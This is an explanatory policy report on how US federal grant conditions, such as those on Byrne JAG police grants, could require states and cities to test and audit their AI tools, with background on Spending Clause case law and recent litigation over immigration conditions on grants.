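# Using Grant and Procurement Conditions to Enforce AI Safety Standards on States, Cities and Police

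## How federal money reaches states, cities and police, and what it says about AI

The United States government gives states and cities money for roads, schools, health care, housing and policing. In return, the recipients accept terms called grant conditions. Congress has used grant conditions to get states to raise the drinking age and to register sex offenders. State agencies, cities and police departments now use artificial intelligence (AI). A grant condition could in principle require them to run an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system does, such as how often it makes errors for different groups of people. It could also require them to pass an audit, in which someone outside the agency checks whether the agency met a stated standard. Very few federal grants require either today.

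### Why Washington pays instead of ordering

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Congress can regulate a company that sells software across state lines, but the Supreme Court has held that it cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or make state and local officers run a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs and sheriffs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. But Congress can offer states money under the Spending Clause (Article I, Section 8) and let them decide whether to accept the terms. Courts review the conditions on that money, asking among other things whether Congress stated them plainly in advance, whether they relate to the program's purpose and whether a state could really refuse.

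A federal agency that buys software can write the tests it wants into the contract. When an agency makes a grant, it gives a state or city money for a public purpose, and the state or city does the buying, often out of the agency's sight. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act distinguishes grants from purchases, but the distinction is not always clear. *One Bad NOFO* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of AI in federal grantmaking by two Cornell researchers, points out that research and development doesn't fit easily into either category, and that an agency can avoid oversight by choosing the wrong label.

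Grants come in two main types. Congress divides a formula grant by a rule based on factors such as population and crime, and every eligible government that applies gets its share. For a discretionary grant, applicants compete and a federal agency picks the winners. A current example is the Justice Department's Model Cities Initiative. The department's Office on Violence Against Women (OVW) told its subscribers that the initiative offers nearly $300 million, for which local governments serving at least 100,000 people may apply. An agency has more room to write its own terms into a discretionary grant because Congress lets it choose whom to fund.

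Some grant conditions, called use restrictions, govern only how the recipient spends the federal money. The Office of Justice Programs' *General Appropriations-Law Restrictions on Use of Federal Award Funds (FY 2026)* lists several, including a ban on spending certain Justice Department grants on a computer network that does not block pornography, except for criminal investigations. A policy condition requires the recipient to adopt a law or practice beyond the funded project. In July 2026 the Justice Department opened a new round of a $3 billion fund called *Bridging Immigration-Related Deficits Experienced Nationwide*. A police department that wants new equipment from the fund must take part in, or commit to joining, a 287(g) partnership, under which local officers help enforce federal immigration law.

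### One grant from statute to monitoring

The Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, or Byrne JAG, is the leading source of federal justice money for states and localities. It is named after a New York City police officer who was murdered while protecting a witness in a drug case. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance runs it.

Congress created the program and set its funding formula in the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), half of each state's share depends on its violent crime and half on its population, with a floor of 0.25 percent of the total. The state government keeps 60 percent of that amount, and its cities and counties get 40 percent, divided in proportion to the violent crime they reported over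 three years. If a town's share is less than $10,000, the money goes to the state, which must spend it on such towns or on the state police who serve them.

The program pays out $298.1 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program*. States and territories get $201.6 million, and 1,190 local awards total $96.5 million. California and its localities get the most, $34.8 million. The average local award is only about $81,000, which matters for any plan to make small departments pay for testing out of the grant. States also pass much of their share to local governments. Texas, for instance, must pass on $9.2 million of its $16.5 million, according to a companion table from the bureau.

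Each year the Bureau then publishes notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs). It posted the notice for states, *BJA FY 2026 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program* (2026), on August 25, 2026 and closed it on September 18. Cities and counties had until October 16 to complete their applications, according to *FY 2026 JAG Local Formula Grant opens with updated equipment guidance* on the law-enforcement news site Police1. A city must also give its governing body 30 days to review the application and let the public comment on it. A city that has not done both in time can still apply, but the Bureau withholds the money until the mayor or other chief executive certifies that both are done.

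The Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200), the government-wide grant rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires every funding notice to describe the program, the criteria for judging applicants, the restrictions and who is eligible. It also governs which costs a grant may cover, what recipients must report and how long they must keep records, and it lets agencies put special conditions on recipients with a poor history. Bateyko and Levy stress that agencies can rarely add rules once the money is flowing, so an AI condition has to be in place before the award.

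The terms become binding in the award document. Massachusetts has posted the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY24 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance (JAG) Program Federal Grant Conditions* for one such award. It lists at least 49 conditions. Condition 16 encourages recipients to ban texting while driving. Condition 43 requires a written justification for any consultant who costs more than $650 a day. Condition 48 bars spending on facial recognition unless the recipient has a policy for its responsible use. The recipient must copy the applicable conditions into every subaward and monitor the agencies that receive one.

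Recipients then report performance data, typically keep their records for three years after the final spending report, and must cooperate with desk reviews and site visits. Larger recipients also undergo a yearly single audit. If a recipient breaks a condition, the department may withhold funds, disallow costs, or suspend or end the award. The Office of Justice Programs' *Guadalupe County Grant Award Letter* (2025) also warned that the department might demand repayment. But Bateyko and Levy report that in practice agencies look for fraud more than they review performance, and rarely use their authority to recover money. The 2024 JAG terms also allow the department not to enforce a condition in special circumstances.

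### The AI that grants support

Police have the widest choice of tools. JAG money may pay for facial recognition, and for drones since Congress added them to the list of program areas. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition*, described departments combining aerial cameras with live video feeds and automated tracking. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, offers $2.5 million for research in *NIJ FY25 Research and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Justice Purposes* (2026). It wants to know how accurately language models write police reports from body-camera recordings, and how well they search and summarize police records.

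The same notice covers uses outside police departments. For state prisons, the Institute asks whether AI counseling and education tools reduce reoffending, and for cities, how well AI threat detection works when an agency adds it to existing security cameras in public transit. Other federal agencies have also nudged their grantees toward AI. Bateyko and Levy found notices in which the Centers for Disease Control suggested using machine learning to identify cases of spina bifida and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed using it to find tenants at risk of eviction. Grants can also lead to uses of AI that nobody planned, as when housing authorities bought cameras with HUD crime-prevention grants and then ran facial recognition on their residents.

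### What 40,514 funding notices contain

Bateyko and Levy studied how often federal agencies put conditions on such uses. They collected notices from Grants.gov, the government's central listing, in three rounds between September 2023 and January 2025. They kept discretionary grants from 2009 to 2024 and excluded the defense and intelligence agencies, which left the full text of 40,514 notices. They searched the text for thirteen terms from OMB's AI memos, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 notices. After reading the matches and removing stray mentions, they had 407 that concerned AI.

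Most of the 407 promote AI. In 124, the agency wanted research on AI. Another 108 paid for education or training, and 60 paid for building or using an AI tool. In 109, the agency only suggested AI as a way to reach some other goal. The remaining six encouraged partnerships with business.

Bateyko and Levy placed 25 of the notices in settings, such as law enforcement, education and health care, where OMB presumes that a federal agency's own AI needs extra safeguards. They caution that a notice rarely gives enough detail to establish that a particular system would be risky, so 25 is a count of settings that deserve a closer look.

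Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2 percent, contained an explicit guardrail on AI. These guardrails either required applicants to disclose something about their use of AI or discouraged or banned it. In 2018 the National Institute of Justice funded AI tools against human trafficking and required grantees to deliver their prototypes for third-party auditing at the end of the award, the closest any of the published examples comes to an audit condition. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" like machine learning in a water-pollution program because it wanted predictions that people could explain. The State Department restricted AI projects in one program partly because it had no expert who could evaluate the proposals. The same lack of expertise would be an obstacle to any evaluation condition, because someone in the grant office has to be able to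 understand the results.

The study's gaps mostly make its total too low. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of a notice to Grants.gov, and many post only a link. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two of the largest research funders, are missing, probably because they run their own listings. The study counted general rules on data or privacy only if the agency tied them to AI.

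The JAG condition on facial recognition falls outside the study for two further reasons. JAG is a formula grant, and "facial recognition" was not among the search terms. Nine is therefore a minimum for federal grants as a whole. The low rate among notices that do discuss AI is harder to discount, although Bateyko and Levy acknowledge that AI may play too small a part in some of these programs to justify extra oversight.

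### Stricter rules for federal agencies' own AI

Federal agencies face much stricter requirements when they use AI themselves. OMB's April 2025 memo M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers costs and possible effects on civil rights. The agency must then monitor its use and consult the people the system affects. OMB gave agencies a year to put these practices in place.

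None of this applies to grants. OMB exempted them in the Biden administration's M-24-10 in 2024, and kept the exemption when the Trump administration replaced that memo with M-25-21. Bateyko and Levy suspect that the first exemption was deliberate, because advocacy groups had asked OMB to cover grants during the comment period and because the Biden administration did attach safety controls to grants in its biosecurity policy. OMB had told grantmakers they could adopt its AI practices voluntarily, but Bateyko and Levy found only two mentions of grants, both in passing, in 22 agencies' plans for complying with M-24-10.

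One argument for leaving grants out is that paperwork keeps some applicants away, as witnesses told Congress in a hearing on transportation grants. A department with an $81,000 award could also spend much of it on an impact assessment. But it is odd that a federal police agency must test a face-matching system before using it to identify suspects, while neither memo requires a city department to test the same system if it buys it with a federal grant.

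The Justice Department documents of 2026 have not closed this gap. In its March 2026 FAQs the Bureau of Justice Assistance repeats the facial recognition condition of 2024 almost word for word. It is much more demanding about other equipment that the same grant can buy:

| Bought with JAG money in 2026 | What the recipient must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Body armor | Require uniformed officers to wear it | Testing to National Institute of Justice standards |
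| Drones | Certify the purchase and have privacy and cybersecurity policies | A Defense Department list of cleared models, and the Bureau's prior approval |
| DNA searches in genealogy databases | Report each use, including whether it led to an arrest and what it cost | Consultation with a prosecutor first |
| Facial recognition | Have a policy on responsible use and show it to the department on request | None |

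The rules for drones show how quickly such terms can change. The 2024 award banned drone purchases, but the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* rules of February 2026 let a department buy one if it gets approval. For the $3 billion fund, the Justice Department's list of equipment that needs special certification includes drones, body cameras, body armor and NIBIN machines, which help match ballistic evidence, but not AI software.

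Research grants come closer to setting conditions on AI, though the wording has softened. In January 2025, the National Institute of Justice required applicants for AI research money to identify risks to safety and rights, in language that Bateyko and Levy trace to M-24-10. In its May 2026 notice, the Institute tells applicants invited to submit full proposals that they "should discuss" potential risks and harms. It also asks researchers to find out how accurate facial recognition is in real-world use. No police department has to answer that question before buying the technology with JAG money.

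## The drinking age and Medicaid: how hard Congress may push states

Congress could close this gap by taking grant money away from states whose police use untested AI. Two Supreme Court cases show how much money it could threaten. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), or *NFIB*, it stopped Congress from cutting off all of a state's Medicaid money if the state refused to extend that health program to more people.

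### The ban on commandeering

Lawyers call the rule against federal orders to states the ban on commandeering. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court applied it to a statute on radioactive waste. The Court upheld the statute's offer of money to states that met deadlines for disposing of their waste, but struck down its requirement that states either take ownership of the waste or regulate it as Congress directed.

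*Printz* extended the same protection to police chiefs and sheriffs five years later. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Court added that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to act, just as it cannot order one to act. *Funding Conditions* (2021), a Congressional Research Service legal survey for members of Congress, explains that the rule exists because the Constitution gives Congress no power to issue orders directly to states. So Congress could not order legislatures to require tests of police AI, order chiefs to run them, or forbid a state to authorize untested tools.

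Chief Justice John Roberts (2012) gave a practical reason for the rule in the leading opinion in *NFIB*. If the federal government directs a state to regulate, voters may blame state officials for a policy that federal officials designed. But if the state was free to refuse the money, voters can fairly hold its officials responsible for taking it.

### The drinking-age law

After the voting age fell to 18 in 1971, 30 states lowered their drinking ages. By 1982 only 14 states still had a drinking age of 21, according to the reference site ProCon. Reports in the 1970s found more teenage car accidents in the states that lowered the drinking age.

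President Reagan signed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act on July 17, 1984. Under the act, the federal government withholds a percentage of highway money from any state where a person under 21 may legally buy alcohol or possess it in public. Congress offered no new money to states that complied. The Cowboy State Daily's *Last Call* (2025) reports that Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming opposed the law and wanted to reward complying states with more transportation money instead.

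South Dakota sued and lost, 7 to 2. The Court first asked whether Congress was spending for the general welfare, a question on which judges defer heavily to Congress. It then applied four limits on grant conditions, which courts still use.

Congress must give states clear notice of a grant condition, a limit that comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Congress had given states money for services to people with developmental disabilities, and had declared in the statute's findings that these people had a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court compared a grant to a contract, which a state must accept "voluntarily and knowingly", and held that the declaration did not bind the states. The Court noted that Congress had used the word "condition" elsewhere in the statute when it meant one, and had not let the government withhold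 money from a state that ignored the findings. In a 2006 case the Court asked whether a state official deciding whether to take the money would clearly understand what the state was agreeing to.

The condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. In *Dole* the Court reasoned that one main purpose of highway spending is safe interstate travel, and that differences in state drinking ages had hindered it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented. She thought Congress could decide how states spent highway money, but that this condition determined "who shall be able to drink liquor".

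The offer must leave the state a real choice. South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of the money from specified highway programs, less than half of one percent of its budget, and the Court called this "relatively mild encouragement".

Finally, Congress may not pay a state to violate the Constitution, a limit that lawyers call the independent constitutional bar. The Court's example was a grant that required a state to inflict cruel and unusual punishment.

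### What the drinking-age condition achieved

All 50 states had a drinking age of 21 within four years of the act. South Dakota changed its law on April 1, 1988, and Wyoming on July 1, both after October 1, 1987, one of the dates for withholding money. Wyoming raised its age reluctantly, to keep its highway money. By then it had a "bloody border" reputation because it drew young drinkers from neighboring states, according to the Cowboy State Daily. Fourteen states had a drinking age of 21 two years before the act, and some of the other 36 may have raised theirs without federal pressure.

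Federal officials could easily check compliance by reading a state's code. The statute's test, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *National Minimum Drinking Age Act*, is whether the purchase or public possession of alcohol by someone under 21 "is lawful" in the state. States had no data to collect or misreport. Compliance also cost a state little apart from lost alcohol sales, while refusal cost it highway money.

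But the test covers only the text of state law. A state could keep all its highway money without ever fining a shopkeeper for selling alcohol to someone under 21, and some states still allow exceptions for people under that age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that in 2012, 24 years after the last state changed its law, 42 percent of high school seniors reported drinking alcohol in the past 30 days.

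Evidence on road deaths suggests that the law saves lives, though it is hard to say how many. *Why 21?*, a page from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which supported the law, cites a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimate that a drinking age of 21 saves about 800 to 900 lives a year. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how many people would have died under a lower age, and since 1988 no state has had a lower age to compare. The 1970s reports could compare states that had lowered the age with states that had not. The FTC reports that drinking among high school seniors fell from 66 percent to 42 percent after the act, and binge drinking from 37 percent to 24 percent. Other things changed over those decades, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the law.

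### Where Medicaid crossed the line

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to open Medicaid to everyone under 65 with an income below 133 percent of the poverty level. Until then, states had to cover only certain groups, such as pregnant women, children and people with disabilities. The federal government would pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people at first and at least 90 percent later. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well.

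Seven justices, in two separate opinions, found the threat to states' existing Medicaid funds unconstitutional. Roberts called it "a gun to the head". Medicaid made up more than 20 percent of the average state's budget and the federal government paid 50 to 83 percent of that, so a state that refused the expansion could lose over 10 percent of its budget. He also thought the expansion was in effect a new program, which states could not have foreseen when they joined the old one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed. She argued that Congress had enlarged an existing program, as it had before, and could have repealed Medicaid and passed a bigger version.

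The Court left the expansion in place but barred the government from taking existing Medicaid funds from states that declined it. It did not say where pressure becomes coercion. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) noted that Roberts left undecided whether cuts of less than 10 percent would be coercive, and that few federal programs are close to Medicaid's size.

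### What a JAG penalty would cost

If Congress withheld 5 percent of Byrne JAG money from any state whose police use untested AI, Texas would lose $825,000 of its $16.5 million. A state on the minimum allocation, whose government keeps about $447,000, would lose roughly $22,000. A penalty on every state and territory would total about $10 million of the $201.6 million they share in fiscal 2026. Withholding 10 percent would double these losses.

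Roberts's figures allow a rough estimate of JAG's share of state budgets. The government expected to spend $3.3 trillion on the existing Medicaid program from 2010 to 2019, or about $330 billion a year, which made up between 10 and 20 percent of the average state's budget. All of JAG, including the awards to cities, comes to $298.1 million. That is less than a thousandth of the annual Medicaid spending, so it equals at most about 0.02 percent of state budgets. The share today is probably smaller because budgets have grown since then.

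| Condition | Money at risk | Share of state budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age of 21 | 5% of certain highway funds | Under 0.5% (South Dakota) | Upheld |
| Medicaid expansion | All Medicaid money | Over 10% | Struck down |
| Tested police AI (hypothetical) | 5% of JAG | Under 0.001% | Very likely valid |
| Tested police AI (hypothetical) | 10% of JAG | Under 0.002% | Very likely valid |

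A coercion challenge would almost certainly fail. In a 2020 case about immigration conditions that the Justice Department had added, the federal appeals court in New York considered the loss of a full year's JAG money and found it "much more akin to Dole than to NFIB". The appeals court for Texas and Louisiana took the same view that year in a case where Louisiana State University stood to lose just under 10 percent of its funding.

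A bigger problem is that the penalty may be so small that a state would accept the loss and carry on. $22,000 buys about 34 days of a consultant's work at $650 a day, the rate above which JAG recipients must justify the fee. Testing every AI system that a state's police use would probably cost more. Congress could threaten all of a state's JAG money, but that would still be a tiny share of the state's budget. It could also threaten a larger fund, such as highway money, but then it would have to explain how a face-matching system relates to safe interstate travel.

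### Old money and new money

Since *NFIB*, lower courts have considered the size of a penalty and also whether the new condition changes a program in degree or in kind. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the 2012 ruling as forbidding Congress to attach "a new kind of requirement" to money that states have come to rely on. Taken literally, that could rule out a JAG penalty of any size, because states have relied on JAG for years and have never had to test AI to get it.

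*Dole* is the obvious answer, because the drinking-age law also attached a new condition to existing funding, and Roberts distinguished it from the Medicaid expansion without questioning it. A judge who looked first at the share of a state's budget at stake would quickly uphold the JAG penalty, but one who looked first at how the condition changes the program might ask whether a grant that pays for officers and equipment has become a program for regulating software. That argument looks weak while the sums are so small, but it would matter more if Congress used a larger grant, and it could also be raised against the 2025–26 attempt to deny broadband money to states with AI laws.

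Congress could avoid the coercion issue by offering new money for AI testing and attaching the condition only to that money. Roberts wrote that nothing in his opinion prevented such an offer. Congress could instead forbid police to spend JAG money on untested AI. Some lower courts hold that the coercion limit doesn't apply to rules about how a state spends the federal money itself. But a department could then buy the untested software with its own funds and use the grant for radios.

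### Clear notice of what counts as tested

"Untested AI" would be a poor phrase to put in a statute, because *Pennhurst* requires funding conditions clear enough for a state official to tell whether they cover a license-plate reader or a language model that drafts police reports. The official would also need to know what kind of evaluation was enough, who had to run it, by what date, and how much money the state could lose. A congressional finding that police ought to test their AI would not be a binding condition.

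Congress could copy the drinking-age law by withholding money from any state where police may lawfully identify suspects with a face-matching system that has no published evaluation. Federal officials could check this by reading state law, but they would not know whether any department had run a proper test. That matters more here than it did with alcohol, because a non-expert can mistake a bad evaluation for a good one.

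Congress must also tell states about a condition before they take the money. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY25 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program* (2026) gives local recipients an expected 48 months to use their awards, so departments could spend under the old terms for about four years after a new condition took effect.

The newest Spending Clause ruling limits whom Congress can punish. Damon Landor, a Rastafarian prisoner in Louisiana, said that guards threw away a copy of a court decision protecting his hair and then shaved his head. He sued them personally under a law that attaches religious protections to federal prison money. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that he could not sue the guards personally, because the prison system had accepted the money and its terms but the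 guards had never agreed to answer such suits. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that South Dakota's young drinkers had not agreed to anything either.

By the same reasoning, a JAG condition alone could not make an officer personally liable for running an untested face search. The state's promise would not bind the software company either, unless the department wrote the terms into its contract. The majority suggested that Congress could get around this by requiring officers to sign their own agreements as a condition of the state's funding, or by requiring the state to pass a law letting people sue them. Otherwise the usual penalty is the loss of the grant.

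### How close the connection must be

A testing condition would easily pass the relatedness test that most courts use. JAG funds criminal justice work, and police may spend it on facial recognition. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to the grant. The federal appeals court for the western states requires only "some relationship", and the federal appeals court in Denver requires little more than a rational connection.

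Justice Clarence Thomas would apply a stricter test. In opinions in 2004 and 2005, he wrote that a condition must have "some obvious, simple, and direct relation" to the spending. A rule that departments must test any AI they buy with JAG money would meet that standard, since it helps ensure the money buys something that works. The hypothetical law would go further by punishing a state because one of its cities bought an untested system with local taxes. Thomas could reasonably say that this has nothing to do with how the grant is spent, and O'Connor's dissent in *Dole* supports that view.

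Lower courts still follow the looser test, but a condition can fail it. In 2020 a federal judge in Colorado ruled that two conditions meant to help immigration enforcement were not sufficiently related to JAG. He described the program's purpose as helping local police with the most urgent problems in their own communities. Testing police tools is much closer to that purpose. Congress could strengthen its case by holding hearings on wrongful arrests or wasted purchases, since courts give weight to such a record when deciding whether spending serves the general welfare.

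The independent constitutional bar is unlikely to be a problem, because a department does not violate anyone's rights by measuring how often its software misidentifies people. A condition that required police to use a particular system could be barred if that system led them to make unlawful searches or to treat racial groups differently.

### Whether cities get the same protection

Much of this law is based on the sovereignty of states, which cities lack. The Supreme Court has not settled whether all four limits protect every kind of recipient. The clear notice requirement probably does, because the Court relied on it in a 2002 case about a private university. Relatedness and coercion are less certain, since both grew out of concern for the powers of states. Cities can point to *Printz*, which covered local officials as well as state ones, and to lower courts that have considered cities'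 challenges to grant conditions without holding that the limits protect only states.

The doubt about coercion matters little for JAG. A city with the average local award of $81,000 would lose about $4,000 from a 5 percent cut and $8,000 from a 10 percent cut, and no court is likely to call either loss coercive.

Who bears the loss matters more. Under the hypothetical law, the state would lose money because of what its cities' police do, so it would have a reason to pass a testing law that covers them all. But Texas must pass on more than half of its award to local governments. Unless Congress protected that part, a town that had tested its software, or had no software to test, would lose money because of another city's police department.

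## Immigration conditions on police grants: what an agency may add by itself

Congress has not passed a law that takes money from states whose police use untested AI. The Justice Department could try writing a testing rule into the JAG award document instead. It has already tried adding grant conditions this way for immigration enforcement. From 2017, and again from 2025, federal agencies required states and cities to help immigration officers in return for grants that Congress had set up for police, disaster relief and roads. Most of the judges who ruled on these conditions struck them down. The rulings depended mostly on whether Congress had let the agency set the condition and whether the agency had given good reasons for it, questions that did not arise in *Dole*.

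### The first round, 2017 to 2021

On January 25, 2017, President Trump signed an executive order against "sanctuary jurisdictions", the states and cities that limit their officers' help to federal immigration agents. He told the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to deny federal grants to any that willfully refused to comply with Section 1373, a statute that bars state and local governments from restricting what their officials share with federal immigration authorities about a person's immigration status. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 2018 that the order violated the separation of powers, because Congress had not made compliance with Section 1373 a condition of the grants.

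The Justice Department also wrote immigration terms into the Byrne JAG awards for fiscal 2017 and 2018. Recipients had to certify compliance with Section 1373, give federal immigration agents access to their jails, and notify those agents before releasing certain prisoners. These were policy conditions because they governed how a city ran its jail even if the grant did not fund the jail.

The department claimed authority from the JAG statute, which requires an applicant to certify, "in a form acceptable to the Attorney General", that it will comply with the statute and with "all other applicable Federal laws". The department argued that Section 1373 was one of those laws. It also cited a provision on the powers of an Assistant Attorney General, "including placing special conditions on all grants".

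The states and cities that sued raised three overlapping objections. The first, based on the separation of powers, was that the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, so an agency that invents a funding condition takes over a power that isn't its own. The second, narrower objection was that the statute creating JAG did not authorize the Attorney General to set this condition. The third was that the condition violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under the APA, a court can set aside an action that exceeds an agency's legal authority or is "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means that the agency gave no reasoned explanation or ignored something important, such as how heavily states relied on the money. The Congressional Research Service points out that a judge may be able to decide such a case on the statute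 and the APA without ruling on the constitutional question.

The appeals courts in Boston, Philadelphia and Chicago all rejected the certification. They read "applicable Federal laws" as the laws that apply to a recipient because it takes the grant. Section 1373 doesn't mention grants, and it covers every state and city whether or not it takes federal money. The Chicago and Philadelphia courts also rejected the department's argument from the "special conditions" provision, because they took the word "including" to refer to powers that Congress had granted elsewhere. The Chicago court held that the Attorney General had violated the separation of powers as well.

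The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, upheld the terms in *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020). It read "form" to cover the content of a certification as well as its layout, so the Attorney General could name the laws that an applicant must certify. It read "applicable" to include laws that apply to the applicant. It found authority for the jail-access and release-notice terms in other clauses of the statute, which require applicants to report information to the department and certify that they have coordinated with affected agencies. The states and New York City also argued that Congress had not given them clear notice. The court replied that the department had given notice, and that Congress can't resolve in advance every question about how a program's requirements apply.

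If the Second Circuit is right, an Attorney General can withhold police grants over a city's compliance with almost any federal law he names, which is a broad power to base on the word "form". The other courts have to explain why Congress wrote "all" if it meant only some. Their best answer is that many federal laws apply to grant recipients because they receive federal money, including the ban on race discrimination in federally funded programs.

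New York City asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, but the Justice Department under President Biden agreed to remove the terms, and the parties dropped the case on March 4, 2021. The Second Circuit's ruling therefore still stands in its own region. In May 2021, New York's attorney general announced the restoration of more than $30 million in public safety grants.

It is hard to say who complied in those years, because the main proof of compliance was a signature. In 2020 the appeals court for the western states protected San Francisco from the certification requirement, holding that the city's sanctuary laws already complied with Section 1373. The department and the city had disagreed about whether the city was obeying that statute. A police chief who certifies that her force tests its AI could end up in the same kind of dispute if nobody has defined what counts as a test.

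### Homeland security grants

President Trump returned to the policy in January 2025 with an order to keep federal funds from sanctuary jurisdictions. On March 27 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added immigration terms to all its grants, which give states about $2 billion a year for purposes ranging from counterterrorism to dam safety. The acting head of its disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had advised against covering every grant. He had listed twelve FEMA programs from which he thought DHS could lawfully withhold money, and recommended exempting disaster grants and fire departments.

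Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Rhode Island. Judge William Smith (2025), in *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency*, listed the conditions for recipients. A recipient had to comply with Section 1373, join federal agents in operations when asked, briefly hold people at the agents' request and let the agents question detainees. It could not publicize the agents' operations. It had to certify all this, impose the same duties on anyone it passed money to, and promise to run no program that "benefits illegal immigrants". A state that refused to certify risked losing every DHS grant.

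DHS argued that Congress had given it broad discretion over these grants, that the terms were clear, and that they were related to the money because enforcing immigration law is part of its mission. The last argument has some force for counterterrorism grants, because most courts ask for only a loose connection, but it is much weaker for dam grants. DHS also argued that the court should not hear the case. The agency said it had dropped the terms from forty programs and was still reviewing thirteen others. It also said the dispute did not belong in an ordinary federal court, because the Tucker Act sends many money claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court had given the Tucker Act argument some support in August 2025, when it let the National Institutes of Health go on ending research grants because claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the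 claims court.

Smith rejected all of these arguments on September 24, 2025. He did not need to decide how much authority DHS had, because he found the terms arbitrary and capricious under the APA and in violation of the Spending Clause. He objected mainly that DHS had repeated its mission, in what he called "platitudes", without explaining why every one of these grants needed such sweeping terms, according to Ocean State Media's *Rhode Island federal judge strikes down Trump edict tying federal disaster aid*.

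After DHS lost in court, it kept the immigration terms in its awards and added a clause under which they would take effect immediately if the injunction ended, according to *Illinois and Others Sued FEMA for Immigration Enforcement Demands for Funding*, a case timeline from the immigration law center ILRC. On October 14, Judge Smith ordered the department to comply and accused the administration of trying to "bully" the states, Ocean State Media reported in *Judge accuses Homeland Security of bullying states into accepting conditions*.

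By then some states had also alleged that DHS cut the awards of at least eight states because they would not lend their police to immigration enforcement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Noem* describes the case. Judge Mary McElroy ruled for the states in December 2025 and ordered the government to restore the money. The government dropped its appeal in that case in May 2026, and its appeal against Smith's ruling on September 1.

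Then DHS put nearly identical terms on its fiscal 2026 grants. The states went back to court, and on November 9, 2026 they won an order enforcing the earlier judgment (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration's Latest Attempt*, 2026). The states have won each time, but they have had to sue again each year to get their grants without the terms.

### Roads, police and elections

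Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced on April 24, 2025 that every recipient of his department's money would have to cooperate with immigration enforcement. Judge John McConnell, also in Rhode Island, blocked the policy in June and struck it down on November 4. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Blocked From Linking Transportation Grants to Immigration* reported his reasoning that Congress had appropriated the money for transportation and had not let the Secretary attach immigration terms to it. He also found the terms arbitrary and coercive, with billions of dollars at stake. He accepted that Congress could have tried to impose such a condition, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. The government appealed on January 2, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*.

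The Justice Department began its second round of immigration conditions with grants for victims of crime. After states sued, it withdrew the conditions from more than $1.3 billion of that money in 2025, then applied them to Byrne JAG and other police grants in 2026. On August 21 the states added those grants to their lawsuit (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition to Protect Law Enforcement Funding*, 2026). They pointed out that immigration plays no part in the formula Congress set for JAG.

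*Federal judge blocks Trump administration from tying police grants to immigration enforcement* (Knapp, 2026) describes terms much like those of 2017, covering access to people in state custody, notice before their release, and rules on immigration information. On November 4, 2026, McConnell held that the department had exceeded its authority and permanently barred it from enforcing the terms against New Jersey, 21 other states and the District of Columbia. New Jersey alone had at stake about $4.2 million in Byrne money for fiscal 2025.

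These victories all came from the federal court in Rhode Island, which must follow the appeals court in Boston, and that appeals court had ruled for the city of Providence in the first round. The states' record there is therefore weak evidence of how a judge in another region would rule, and the injunctions protect only the governments that sued. In October 2025 San Francisco, Santa Clara and Tucson sued in California over terms on federal community policing grants, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cities Sue Trump Over Conditions on Local Policing Grants* (2025). One term required them to certify that they complied with the administration's own interpretation of antidiscrimination law.

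The administration has also set grant conditions on subjects other than immigration. On July 23, 2026, twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued over FEMA's terms for that year's emergency-management grants. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* describes them, the terms required states to verify voters' citizenship, use hand-marked paper ballots and audit their elections afterwards. A state that refused could lose at least 20 percent of its money from one homeland security program, according to the Associated Press report *More than 24 states sue Trump administration* (Casey, 2026). Arizona and North Carolina joined the suit but not its claims about immigration.

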